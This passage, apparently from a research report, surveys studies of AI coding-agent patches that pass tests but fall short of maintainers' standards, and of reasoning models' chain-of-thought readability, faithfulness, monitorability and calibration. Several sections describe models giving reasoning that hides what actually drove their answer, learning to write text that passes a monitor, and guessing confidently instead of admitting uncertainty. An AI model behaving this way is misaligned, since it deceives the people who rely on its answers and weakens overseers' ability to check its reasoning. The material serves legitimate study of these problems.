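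METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) used a larger sample and real maintainers. Four maintainers from the scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest projects reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. To measure how strict they were, METR also included 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The reviewers were not told which patches were human-written, and they accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%.

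Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have refused roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' test scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted merge scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR also estimated the task length, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers.

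Some of these rejections concern correctness. The maintainers could reject a patch because of its code quality, because it broke other code, or because it didn't properly solve the issue. The last two are failures of correctness, which the tests are meant to measure, so better tests would catch some of them. The 24 points therefore overstate the neglect of design and style.

In other ways the study favored the agents. Maintainers ignored the absence of new tests, and METR removed leftover debugging files before the review. But each agent had only one attempt, while human contributors normally get comments and try again. METR expects that better prompting could resolve many of the problems, and does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code.

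### Review requirements that a program can test

Because maintainers disagree, *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns review requirements into tests. The researchers collected comments from real code reviews, kept those that a program could check, and built 303 repair tasks around them in 75 Python projects. In one task, a data-export function silently accepts types of data that it can't handle. A functional test checks that the patched function raises an error, and a separate constraint test checks that the error message names the unsupported type. A patch can easily raise the error without naming the type, and so pass only the functional test.

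Four models attempted every task twice, once with only the issue and once with the constraint written out as well. The results, with counts for the first condition calculated from the published rates, were as follows:

| Model | Passed functional tests, constraint unstated | Of these, broke the constraint | Passed functional tests, constraint stated | Of these, broke the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
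| GPT-5.5 | 229 | 45% | 227 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 212 | 46% | 202 | 36% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 217 | 49% | 187 | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48 | 79% | 28 | 54% |
| All four | 706 | 49% | 644 | 34% |

The condition without the constraint is closer to free-riding, since the agent has only the issue and the project to go on. About half of the working repairs met the constraint anyway. That figure doesn't apply to review requirements in general, because He and colleagues discarded any task in which every plausible repair would satisfy the constraint, which removed the qualities that come automatically with correctness. They also removed requests about documentation, tests, formatting and naming, some of which probably need the most separate work.

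When the agents knew the constraint, the number of patches that satisfied both sets of tests rose from 360 to 423, but the number that worked fell by 62. The extra requirement seems to have interfered with the repair, but each model attempted each task only once per condition, so some of the change may be due to chance.

Whether stating the constraint is worthwhile depends on the value of a patch that works but breaks it. Suppose a fully acceptable patch is worth 1 and a non-compliant one is worth v. Stating the constraint adds 63 acceptable patches and removes 125 non-compliant ones, so it is worthwhile if v is below 63/125, or about 0.5. For GPT-5.5 alone, the threshold is 0.95, so stating the constraint is nearly always worthwhile. For GPT-5.4-mini, it is only 0.25. The stronger model could take on the extra requirement with hardly any loss of function, so function and compliance competed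 much less for it.

### Why estimates of the gap differ

The gap was much smaller in another recent benchmark. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, built tasks from records of developers working with coding agents. A patch had to pass hidden tests and then a language model's review of its clarity, design and fit with the project. The model rejected only 2.1% of the test-passing patches on public projects and 12.6% in one company's large codebase.

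| Judge of the passing patches | Share that fell short |
|---|---|
| METR's staff, 2025 | 4 of 4 |
| Maintainers, in METR's 2026 study | About half, after adjustment |
| Constraint tests by He and colleagues, constraint unstated | 49% |
| The same tests, constraint stated | 34% |
| Language model used by Lu and colleagues, public projects | 2.1% |
| The same language model, company codebase | 12.6% |

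Much of the spread comes from how high each study sets its standard. In Lu and colleagues' study, the language model gave each patch 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three criteria, where 1 meant good enough to merge. A patch passed with a total of 3 unless the judge repeatedly found a serious defect. Lu and colleagues also dropped any task whose reference solution, the code the developer and agent originally produced, failed this check. The study by He and colleagues did nearly the opposite, keeping a task only if a natural working repair would violate the constraint.

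The language model may also have been too lenient. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026) warns that researchers have yet to validate scores of this kind as measures of non-functional quality. Engineers at the company endorsed at least 97% of the criteria they examined, but that check did not cover the scores the model gave.

Of these estimates, the maintainers' decisions are closest to what a project would do with a patch, but they cover only three projects, and the gap ranged from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. A large, mature project has reason to insist on documentation and consistent style, while someone writing a script to use for one afternoon may want neither. The first best differs between those cases, so the same patch can be good work for the script and seriously neglected work for the project.

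The type of task matters too. *SWE Atlas* (2026) includes refactoring tasks, in which agents reorganise code without changing what it does. Every model would pass between 60% and 80% of these tasks if the benchmark only ran tests. Adding written criteria for engineering quality lowers the pass rates much more than it does on tasks where agents write tests. One would expect this, because the whole purpose of refactoring is better structure, and tests can mainly confirm that nothing broke.

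### Does the gap narrow as pass rates rise?

The answer depends on how one measures the gap. Suppose maintainers would merge half of all passing patches, whichever agent wrote them. An agent that passes 40% of its tasks would have 20% merged, and one that passes 80% would have 40% merged. The gap doubles from 20 to 40 points, yet the project gets twice as many acceptable patches and the quality of a typical passing patch is unchanged.

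METR found weak evidence that the gap between test scores and adjusted merge scores is widening. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster, a difference significant only at the 10% level. Among models that led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap appeared to narrow in scikit-learn but widened in the other two projects. The gap in points would also widen if a constant share of passing code were refused as test scores rose, so these results don't show that the neglect of unmeasured quality is getting worse.

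The share of passing patches that fall short is a better guide to free-riding. When the constraint was unstated, He and colleagues found that this share was 79% for GPT-4o-mini and between 45% and 49% for the three stronger models. The comparison can't establish that better correctness caused the difference, because it covers only four models, which differ in far more than their functional success.

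Models with similar test scores can still differ in code quality. METR's sample included 60 passing patches by Claude Opus 4, 61 by GPT-5 and 63 by Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of the Claude models. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality, with little change in the number of tests passed.

More recent models show a similar pattern. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash score within 0.9 points of each other on DeepSWE, a benchmark scored by tests. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) reports a 34.8-point spread among the same four models when they are scored on experts' written criteria, which include rules against changes that a reviewer would refuse. Only some of that spread reflects unmeasured quality, because the two benchmarks use different tasks and the second gives partial credit for incomplete work. The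 paper calls the comparison indicative.

The agent program that runs a model can also affect the quality of its code. In the company codebase studied by Lu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra passed the functional tests in 21.4% of its attempts with either agent program, Codex or OpenCode. Its patches satisfied the quality judge 94.6% of the time with Codex and 78.6% with OpenCode.

### The next change to the same code

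A reviewer predicts whether code will be easy to maintain. Two studies tested this by having agents make further changes to it.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed the contents of some functions from existing projects and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only rewrites that passed the same tests as the human original. An agent then tried to solve a real issue twice, once in the project with the human functions and once with the agent's. Across four models and four benchmarks, agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by as much as 13.1 points, and did as well or better in the other four.

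The average loss was about 4 points when the second task was to fix a bug and about 8 when it was to refactor. Measures of complexity and length mostly did not explain which cases went wrong. Subtle differences in how the code checked inputs and handled errors predicted this better. Tools that assess structure could easily miss such differences, which is another reason not to read too much into the unchanged CodeQL and CodeScene results.

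In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. They took 100 sequences of three consecutive changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempted each later change twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier patches and once starting from its own.

The share of tasks agents solved was 5.6 points lower when they built on their own work. But two-thirds of the versions they had produced already failed some earlier test, and the loss was concentrated in those versions. The disadvantage disappeared when the agent's earlier code had passed every test so far and had not already solved the next task. The estimate was then 2.7 points in favour of the agent's own code (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1), so for these tasks, code that passed its tests was also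 good enough to build on.

The size of the changes may explain part of the disagreement. The median human patch in the second study altered 17 lines in one file, whereas the largest loss in the first study came from a benchmark with longer edits across several files. Correctness may be a fairly good sign of maintainability in small repairs, but a weaker one when the author has to decide how the parts of a program fit together. In both studies, the later maintainer was also an AI agent. A person might struggle with code that an agent can extend easily, but neither study tested this.

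### Which qualities come with correctness

Understanding the project is the most plausible shared effort. An agent that traces how other code uses a function is more likely to find the real cause of a bug, and it also learns which interfaces it must preserve and which existing tools it could reuse. The constraint tests fit this account to some extent. When He and colleagues stated the constraints, the three stronger models satisfied 74% to 82% of those about details close to the repair, such as keeping arguments in order or distinguishing a missing value from an empty one, but only 46% to 63% of those that required the repair to cover more general cases or to release resources properly afterwards. These categories overlap, and some are small.

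An agent won't necessarily use what it knows about a project. *SWE Atlas* found that when writing tests, models followed project-wide conventions fairly well but often overlooked helper functions in the module they were working on. The code ran without those helpers, so the tests gave the agent no reason to look for them.

Careful handling of unusual inputs is also close to correctness. It is unmeasured only because the existing tests omit those inputs, and a developer could add tests for many of them.

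Efficiency seems to need more separate work. Checking whether a change makes a program faster requires running it repeatedly under controlled conditions, which testing its output doesn't. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran 30 performance fixes that agents had written and maintainers had merged. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three fell short of it, and nine showed no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that no test covered. Maintainers' approval is evidently an imperfect measure of efficiency too, and their decisions followed an agent's track record in the project more closely than the content of the fix.

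Documentation is the clearest case of dedicated effort. An agent may have to understand a function before it can explain it, but writing the explanation won't make a hidden test pass. Neither will adding tests for future maintainers, unless the agent uses them to check its own work. Formatting also takes a separate step, though an automatic formatter makes it quick. If a project needs documentation, the first best includes the time to write it, so an agent guided only by hidden tests will leave some of that work undone however good its repairs become. A developer who can add only one score therefore has more reason to score documentation than a quality that already improves with correctness.

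Some work on correctness might make code harder to maintain. An agent that can't see the tests has a reason to add checks for every input it can imagine, and each check adds code that somebody has to read. In a text-slicing task that METR describes, the agent's function checked the type of all three arguments and came with a new helper function, while the human version had neither. One example can't establish a negative spillover, and the evidence from patch sizes is mixed. Sun and colleagues found that the later Claude model changed fewer lines than the earlier one on the issues both had solved, while the later DeepSeek model changed more.

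It remains unclear whether code that passes its tests is also secure. Few of the most frequent CodeQL findings in that study concerned security, but SWE-bench Lite consists mainly of ordinary bug repairs, which give a model little opportunity to introduce or prevent a serious vulnerability.

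## Models rewarded for right answers: is the written reasoning readable and faithful?

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers often train these models by rewarding correct answers without scoring the reasoning. This closely resembles Wang and Huang's example of free-riding, in which reasoning effort improves both accuracy and coherence.

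The bakery owner may read the reasoning to follow how the assistant reached her total, while an engineer who oversees the assistant may read it to check whether anything improper influenced the total. Readability is how easily a person can follow the words. Coherence is whether the steps fit together and support the answer. Faithfulness is whether the text reflects what determined the answer.

Suppose the owner mentions that her brother-in-law calculated the total as 41,200. The assistant adopts his figure and then writes a neat calculation that arrives at 41,200. The text is readable and may look coherent, but it is unfaithful because the calculation had no influence on the answer. A jumble of half-sentences in two languages could be faithful if the assistant used it to work out the total.

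### How researchers test the text

Researchers can measure readability by asking people to rate the text or by counting something simple, such as the share of words in the expected language. They can measure coherence by having a person or another model check each step against a worked solution or a set of documents. Faithfulness is harder to test because nobody can look up what determined the answer. A common method, explained in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), is to insert a cue that sways the answer, like the brother-in-law's figure, and see whether the reasoning describes its influence. Researchers can also cut or replace part of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

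Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, divide faithfulness into three requirements. Write P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer:

- Sufficiency: C contains enough to predict A, so the remaining uncertainty, H(A | C), is low.
- Completeness: once we know C, P tells us almost nothing more about A, so the extra information, I(P; A | C), is close to zero.
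- Necessity: changing C changes A.

The invented calculation meets the first two requirements, because anyone who reads it can predict the answer and the prompt then adds nothing. It fails the third, because the assistant would have answered 41,200 after any text. Jia and colleagues call the requirements logically independent, but a text that settles the answer is automatically complete, since the prompt can never add more information about the answer than the text leaves uncertain. Only a test that changes the prompt or the text can detect a good rationalisation.

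### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: more right answers in less readable text

The best-known early example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from January 2025. Its Chinese developer, DeepSeek-AI, reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that the company trained R1-Zero from a base model without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. A program rewarded correct answers and, with equal weight, the use of markers to separate the reasoning from the answer, but nothing scored the content of the reasoning.

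The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same question. An attempt with reward r has the advantage

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable, along with whatever style of reasoning they happen to contain.

Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. Some of this is free-riding, since a reader who wants answers checked gets more checking even though training did not reward it directly. But the text was hard to read, and some chains of thought switched between English and Chinese.

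DeepSeek then tested an extra reward for language consistency on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. The reward is the share of words in the target language. As correctness training continued, the model's language consistency gradually deteriorated without this reward but stayed stable with it. Because the decline happened within one model during training, it is good evidence of a negative spillover.

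The language reward slightly lowered scores on a coding benchmark and left scores on a mathematics benchmark about the same. DeepSeek included the reward in the training of R1, the successor to R1-Zero. The effect on scores may be different for R1, which is far larger than the model in the experiment.

This drift can occur even if correctness training doesn't favour mixed languages. An attempt that switches to Chinese halfway and reaches the right total earns the same reward as one that stays in English, so training doesn't discourage the switch. The slight loss in coding suggests that switching may also help a little. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found a more systematic drift under GRPO in several languages. During training, the reasoning reverted to the language that had dominated the model's original training data, and performance in languages with little data fell severely.

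The language reward covers only one part of readability. A chain of thought written entirely in English gets the full reward even if it contains repeated false starts. R1 was also still prone to reasoning in English when users wrote in languages other than English or Chinese, according to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's report.

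### What the later stages of R1 improved

Guo and colleagues also published scores for each stage of R1's development, which show how much the quality of its final replies depended on correctness training. IF-Eval tests whether a reply follows instructions about its form. In Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, a language model acts as judge and picks the better of two replies. The judge saw only the final replies, so these scores do not measure how readable the chain of thought is.

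| Stage | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 53.6 | 24.7 |
| New start from readable examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 77.0 | 50.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 73.2 | 55.8 |
| More examples, including general writing | 78.1 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 62.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with preference rewards added (R1) | 79.8 | 83.3 | 92.3 | 87.6 |

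Reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the AIME score by 15 points. AlpacaEval rose by about 6 points, IF-Eval hardly moved and Arena-Hard fell by about 4. In the last stage, when DeepSeek also rewarded replies that a preference model rated highly, AlpacaEval rose by 25 points and Arena-Hard by 17. The judged quality of the replies therefore improved little with correctness training and much more when DeepSeek rewarded it directly. But the final jump may overstate the effect of the direct reward, because DeepSeek used Arena-Hard's prompt format to collect the preferences that trained the preference model.

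The AIME score fell from 77.9 to 59.0, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples in the new start. The language reward did not cause the fall, because it came only in the following stage. The final R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME, but lower on another mathematics competition (78.8 against 88.1) and on graduate-level science questions (71.5 against 75.8). The two models' training also differed in other ways, so none of these differences isolates the effect of making the text readable.

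### Right answers from flawed steps

A correctness reward does give a model some reason to write coherent steps, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, express this incentive in a short formula. Let α be the probability that the model's reasoning is valid, and ε the probability that flawed reasoning reaches the right answer anyway. If valid reasoning always succeeds, the expected reward is

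α + ε(1 − α) = ε + (1 − ε)α.

Each increase in α therefore raises the reward by 1 − ε times that increase. If flawed reasoning never succeeded, rewarding right answers would amount to rewarding valid reasoning. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a pure guess is right a quarter of the time, which reduces the incentive to reason validly by a quarter.

To see how often this matters, Ye and colleagues had Claude judge the reasoning in 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model. Claude found flaws in 26% of the correct responses. If half of all the model's attempts were valid, the formula would put ε at about 36%, well above what guessing could achieve on problems with open-ended answers. This may be partly because some flaws are slips that don't affect the final answer. Either way, a correctness reward would reinforce the flawed step along with the rest.

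To reduce flawed reasoning, Ye and colleagues use a second model to score each step. Before every update, they discard the correct attempts with the weakest steps. Dropping half of the correct attempts this way removes 66% of the flawed ones, compared with 50% if the half were chosen at random. The share of flawed attempts among the correct ones that remain falls from 26% to about 18%. They report that this filter improves both answer accuracy and reasoning quality, so their results show no sign that the two compete.

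*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked the quality of individual reasoning steps during training. Its questions require a model to combine facts from several documents, and the dataset identifies the evidence each answer needs. The paper calls a step faithful if this evidence supports it. That is closer to coherence than to faithfulness as this report uses those terms, because a model can write well-supported steps and still get its answer some other way.

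Before training, the evidence supported 51.4% of the reasoning steps that Qwen2.5-7B wrote. Training with a correctness reward raised the share of right answers on the same kind of question from 59.2% to 79.4%, but it did not meaningfully increase the share of supported steps. Neither did TruthRL, a method that also penalises false answers.

Gui and colleagues then rewarded the steps directly. Their method reinforces only the steps that the evidence supports in attempts that do better than the rest of their group, and penalises only the unsupported steps in attempts that do worse. The share of supported steps rose to 82.5%. The method also changes the reward for the final answer so that a model is rewarded for stating that it cannot answer.

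The direct reward lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on the questions used for training, but by only 0.4 points on average over three sets of questions. With a Llama model instead of Qwen, the direct reward gave higher average accuracy than the correctness reward. Rewarding the steps without changing the reward for answers lowered Qwen's average accuracy more, by 5 points. The full method used about 14% more processor time, and someone also has to identify the evidence for every training question.

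The rise to 82.5% probably overstates the improvement a reader would notice, because Gui and colleagues measured it by the criterion they had trained the model to meet. The improvement was smaller in a fairer test, which used school mathematics problems that were not part of the training. In that test, another model compared each step with a worked solution and found support for 68.3% of the steps in correct answers, compared with 52.3% after ordinary correctness training.

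### Does the reasoning mention what influenced the answer?

Well-supported steps can still leave out the real reason for an answer, so researchers also use cues to test faithfulness. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and co-authors (2025) found that faithfulness improved early in training for correct answers, then levelled off short of its maximum, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

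Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, investigated when this early improvement occurs. They use "monitorability" to mean the degree to which a chain of thought lets an observer see how the model reached its decision. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model derived from R1, and rewarded only correct answers and the required format. They varied the training data among mathematics, code, science, instruction-following tasks and mixtures of these. In instruction-following tasks, a response is correct if it satisfies constraints that a program can check.

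For most of their tests, they inserted hints into questions and had another language model, the monitor, read the reasoning to detect the hints' influence. The score is the share of influenced cases the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced cases it clears. A monitor that gets 80% of both kinds right scores 0.64. One that ignores the text and flags half the cases at random scores 0.25, so a score near 0.25 means the text helps very little.

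The table shows the average gains for the two models on tests in science, code and general knowledge.

| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

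Most of the gain came early, as Chen and co-authors had found, but its size depended heavily on the data. After training on science, Qwen3-4B became slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less monitorable on code. Xiong and colleagues' method somewhat exaggerates the early rise, because it compares the best result from the first 300 steps with the starting point, and later results with that best one. A score that only fluctuated at random would also appear to rise at first and then stay about level.

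The highest scores were 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and 0.57 for the smaller model. At these scores, a monitor equally good at catching and clearing would still be wrong in about 20% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 25% for the smaller model. Both models reached their highest scores after 600 steps on mixed data followed by 600 on instruction following. This was more training than the models in the table had, which may account for part of the advantage. Qwen3-4B scored 0.63 after 800 steps on all four kinds of data together.

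Xiong and colleagues found a weak relationship between improvements in accuracy and improvements in monitorability, and its direction changed from case to case. This suggests that monitorability is not simply a by-product of accuracy. For the smaller model, accuracy and monitorability tended to rise together in mathematics and move in opposite directions in other subjects. For Qwen3-4B, they moved in opposite directions in mathematics and together in code. Training on instruction following alone made the smaller model highly monitorable while its overall performance fell substantially.

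The gain instead seems to come from a narrower range of responses. Training on a correctness reward makes a model's output more predictable, and model versions with more predictable output were usually more monitorable. Their attention mechanisms also gave more weight to the prompt. Attention from the answer to the reasoning tended to be lower in the more monitorable versions. A model could therefore score well on monitorability because it follows the prompt closely, even if its answer depends little on its written reasoning.

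Xiong and colleagues checked this possibility by changing the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changed too. The results agreed well with the hint tests on most tasks for Qwen3-4B. For the smaller model, they agreed well in mathematics but less consistently on general questions.

One of their experiments is directly relevant to Wang and Huang's example. They trained the smaller model on mathematics with a limit of 4,096, 6,144 or 8,192 tokens per response. Giving the model more room to reason slightly improved performance, the measured quality, but lowered average monitorability, an unmeasured one, from 0.36 to 0.34 and then 0.29. The experiment covers only one small model and one subject, but it gives a reason not to assume that more reasoning always produces more informative text.

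The difficulty of the training problems had an even larger effect. Average monitorability was 0.39 after training on easy problems, 0.36 after a mixture and 0.21 after hard ones, where the model rarely found a right answer to learn from.

### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

Comparisons between models suggest that rewarding correct answers makes models' answers depend more on their written reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured how often individual reasoning steps were necessary to the answer in 16 models. On school mathematics problems, steps were necessary 88% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini, 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and below 18% for general-purpose models. The paper attributes the difference to the reinforcement learning that o4-mini and R1 received.

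These models differ in much besides their training rewards, and Grok-4 adds to the doubt about whether training explains their behaviour. Its reasoning mode showed little dependence on the written steps, and the paper classifies it separately from o4-mini and R1. But Grok-4's developer had not disclosed whether it used the same kind of training, and the paper based the classification on the model's behaviour, which the training was supposed to explain.

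*RFEval* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It interfered with models' reasoning, checked whether the text and the answer remained consistent, and found that post-training with reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful. A typical failure is a silent correction, where the text contains an error that the model never retracts, but the answer is still right. A correctness reward gives such an answer full credit. The paper also points out that a model can follow its stated reasoning consistently to a wrong answer, so accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness.

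*Of Chains and Gains* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence through a before-and-after comparison. It studied models that look at a picture, write about its quality and then score it. Training rewarded scores that were close to the average human rating, or that put pairs of pictures in the right order. To test whether the scores depended on the written reasoning, the researchers kept the picture but swapped in the model's reasoning about a different picture. The table gives the rank correlation between the models' scores and human ratings for one set of pictures, where 1 is perfect agreement.

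| Model | With its own reasoning | With reasoning about another picture |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, before training | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| The same, rewarded for close scores | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| The same, rewarded for correct order | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 32 billion parameters, before training | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| The same, rewarded for close scores | 0.82 | 0.39 |

Before training, the wrong reasoning drastically reduced the models' accuracy. After training, the smaller model's scores hardly depended on its written reasoning, and the larger model's scores depended on its own reasoning less than before.

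However, the reasoning had become much more useful. When Li and colleagues gave the untrained 7-billion-parameter model the text that its trained version (the one rewarded for close scores) had written about the same pictures, the untrained model's correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.88. When they gave the trained version the untrained model's text, its correlation fell only from 0.89 to 0.88. In Jia and colleagues' terms, the reward made the reasoning more sufficient and less necessary. Readers who want to learn about the picture benefit from free-riding, but the reasoning has become a worse guide to how the model chose its score.

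### What separates the cases

The disagreement is partly due to differences between tasks. A model can judge a picture's sharpness directly from the picture, so it can improve its scores without using its written reasoning. But it can't work through a long repayment schedule without recording intermediate results somewhere, and the chain of thought is an obvious place. When the answer depends on the written steps, improving accuracy also takes effort on those steps, and this is the kind of shared effort that produces a spillover. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work by Emmons and co-authors, which found that models are easier to monitor on tasks that require multi-step computation.

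In tests by Xiong and colleagues, monitorability fell as logic puzzles grew larger, and it was lower on difficult science questions than on easier ones. They suggest that a model may rely on a hint without saying so when a problem is beyond its ability. If they are right, written reasoning is most revealing on problems that need several steps but that the model can still solve reliably.

Even when a task needs the steps, it may not need an explanation of where they came from. Jia and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic problems that came with a guess from a supposed Stanford professor. The guess was right three times out of four, so adopting it was an easy way to earn reward. Writing "I used the professor's figure" earns no extra reward for correctness, so the admission is dedicated effort that the model has no reason to make. The same applies to the assistant that copied the brother-in-law's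 total.

Jia and colleagues keep the reward the same and change how the model learns from it. In one version, the answer cannot draw directly on the prompt while the training algorithm calculates an update, so the relevant information has to pass through the reasoning. They report that methods of this kind made shortcuts more visible in the text. Developers may therefore be able to strengthen the spillover from a measured quality to an unmeasured one without finding a way to score the unmeasured one.

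The choice of test can change the conclusion too. When Li and colleagues replaced the untrained model's reasoning with meaningless filler, its scores did not get worse, which suggests it did not need the reasoning. Yet it followed reasoning about the wrong picture so closely that its accuracy vanished. Jia and colleagues found a similar conflict between two models in cases where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases and a model derived from R1 in 54.3%, but the R1-derived model ranked higher on one of their measures of necessity.

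Some differences between training methods may be due to chance. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak up during a group conversation. One reward depended only on the decision. Another added a 30% bonus for correct decisions that changed when the researchers cut the reasoning short. Neither reward measurably improved decision quality, and the small differences that appeared were within the variation between repeated training runs with the same reward. Several gaps between training sets in the monitorability table are only a few hundredths, so such variation could matter there too.

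Mendi and Bent also identify a reason their rewards achieved so little. If all attempts at a question lead to the same decision, they receive the same correctness reward, so every advantage under GRPO is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. This happened even when the model was confidently wrong. A correctness reward can therefore improve reasoning, or anything that comes with it, only on questions where some attempts succeed and others fail.

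When a spillover is weak, developers can reward the neglected quality directly, as DeepSeek did with language and Gui and colleagues did with supported steps. DeepSeek could check the text against a target language, and Gui and colleagues could check it against a set of documents. Developers usually have no such reference for the real cause of an answer. They could reward reasoning that satisfies a monitor, but Xiong and colleagues cite several studies in which this made models harder to monitor, because the models learned to write text that passed the check. Faithfulness is therefore harder to turn into a measured quality than readability or coherence, and correctness training alone often produces only a modest amount of it.

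## Right-or-wrong grading: do models know when they are unsure?

A program that checks a model's answers can also compare the model's stated confidence with how often it is right. This makes honest confidence easier to measure than faithfulness, yet most training and testing ignore it. If the model doesn't say it is unsure, the bakery owner could base her decision on a guess about the ambiguous fee clause.

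A model can express doubt by attaching a confidence to its answer or by abstaining, which means saying "I don't know" instead of answering. It is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Zero is a perfect score, but a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence also scores zero, and its user can't tell which answers to check. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the probability that a random right answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one. A score of 0.5 means that stated confidence doesn't separate right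 answers from wrong ones at all.

### Why a guess always pays

Suppose a model's best answer has a probability p of being right. The usual grade is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a blank, so answering earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

while "I don't know" earns 0. A guess is better whenever p is above zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to an exam in which students lose nothing by bluffing. If two models know the same things but only one admits when it is unsure, the one that always guesses gets the higher score. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if it knew, and in three attempts it produced three different wrong dates. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists widely cited benchmarks that grade in this way, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench.

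The owner would want the assistant to abstain more often. Suppose a right total is worth 1 to her, a wrong one −c, and "I don't know" 0. An answer with probability p of being right is then worth p − c(1 − p) on average, so she prefers "I don't know" when p is below c/(1 + c). If a wrong total does three times as much harm as a right one does good, that threshold is 75%. A model that maximizes only the usual grade would answer even at 5%.

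Abstention therefore trades off directly against measured accuracy, so training on correctness should reduce it. Stated confidence, by contrast, doesn't affect the grade. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes the correctness reward as independent of confidence, so it penalizes a confident error no more than a hesitant one. Stated confidence could become more or less honest during training, depending on what else changes.

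### Longer reasoning and better-stated confidence

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six models that reason at length with ordinary versions built on the same underlying models, each with about 32 billion parameters. Every model answered a question, assessed its confidence and chose one of ten labelled ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Across six datasets, the reasoning models did better on every measure of calibration in 33 of 36 comparisons.

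The table shows three of the pairs on two sets of factual questions, with the ordinary model first.

| Models | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA calibration error | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill-Qwen | 71.8%, 72.7% | 0.129, 0.042 | 51.7%, 49.1% | 0.297, 0.195 |
| GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 | 81.4%, 82.4% | 0.084, 0.029 | 64.0%, 57.0% | 0.246, 0.209 |
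| EXAONE-3.5 and EXAONE-Deep | 71.5%, 68.7% | 0.130, 0.104 | 51.1%, 45.2% | 0.302, 0.288 |

On NonambigQA, all three reasoning models were less accurate but better calibrated, so their calibration did not improve simply because they knew more answers.

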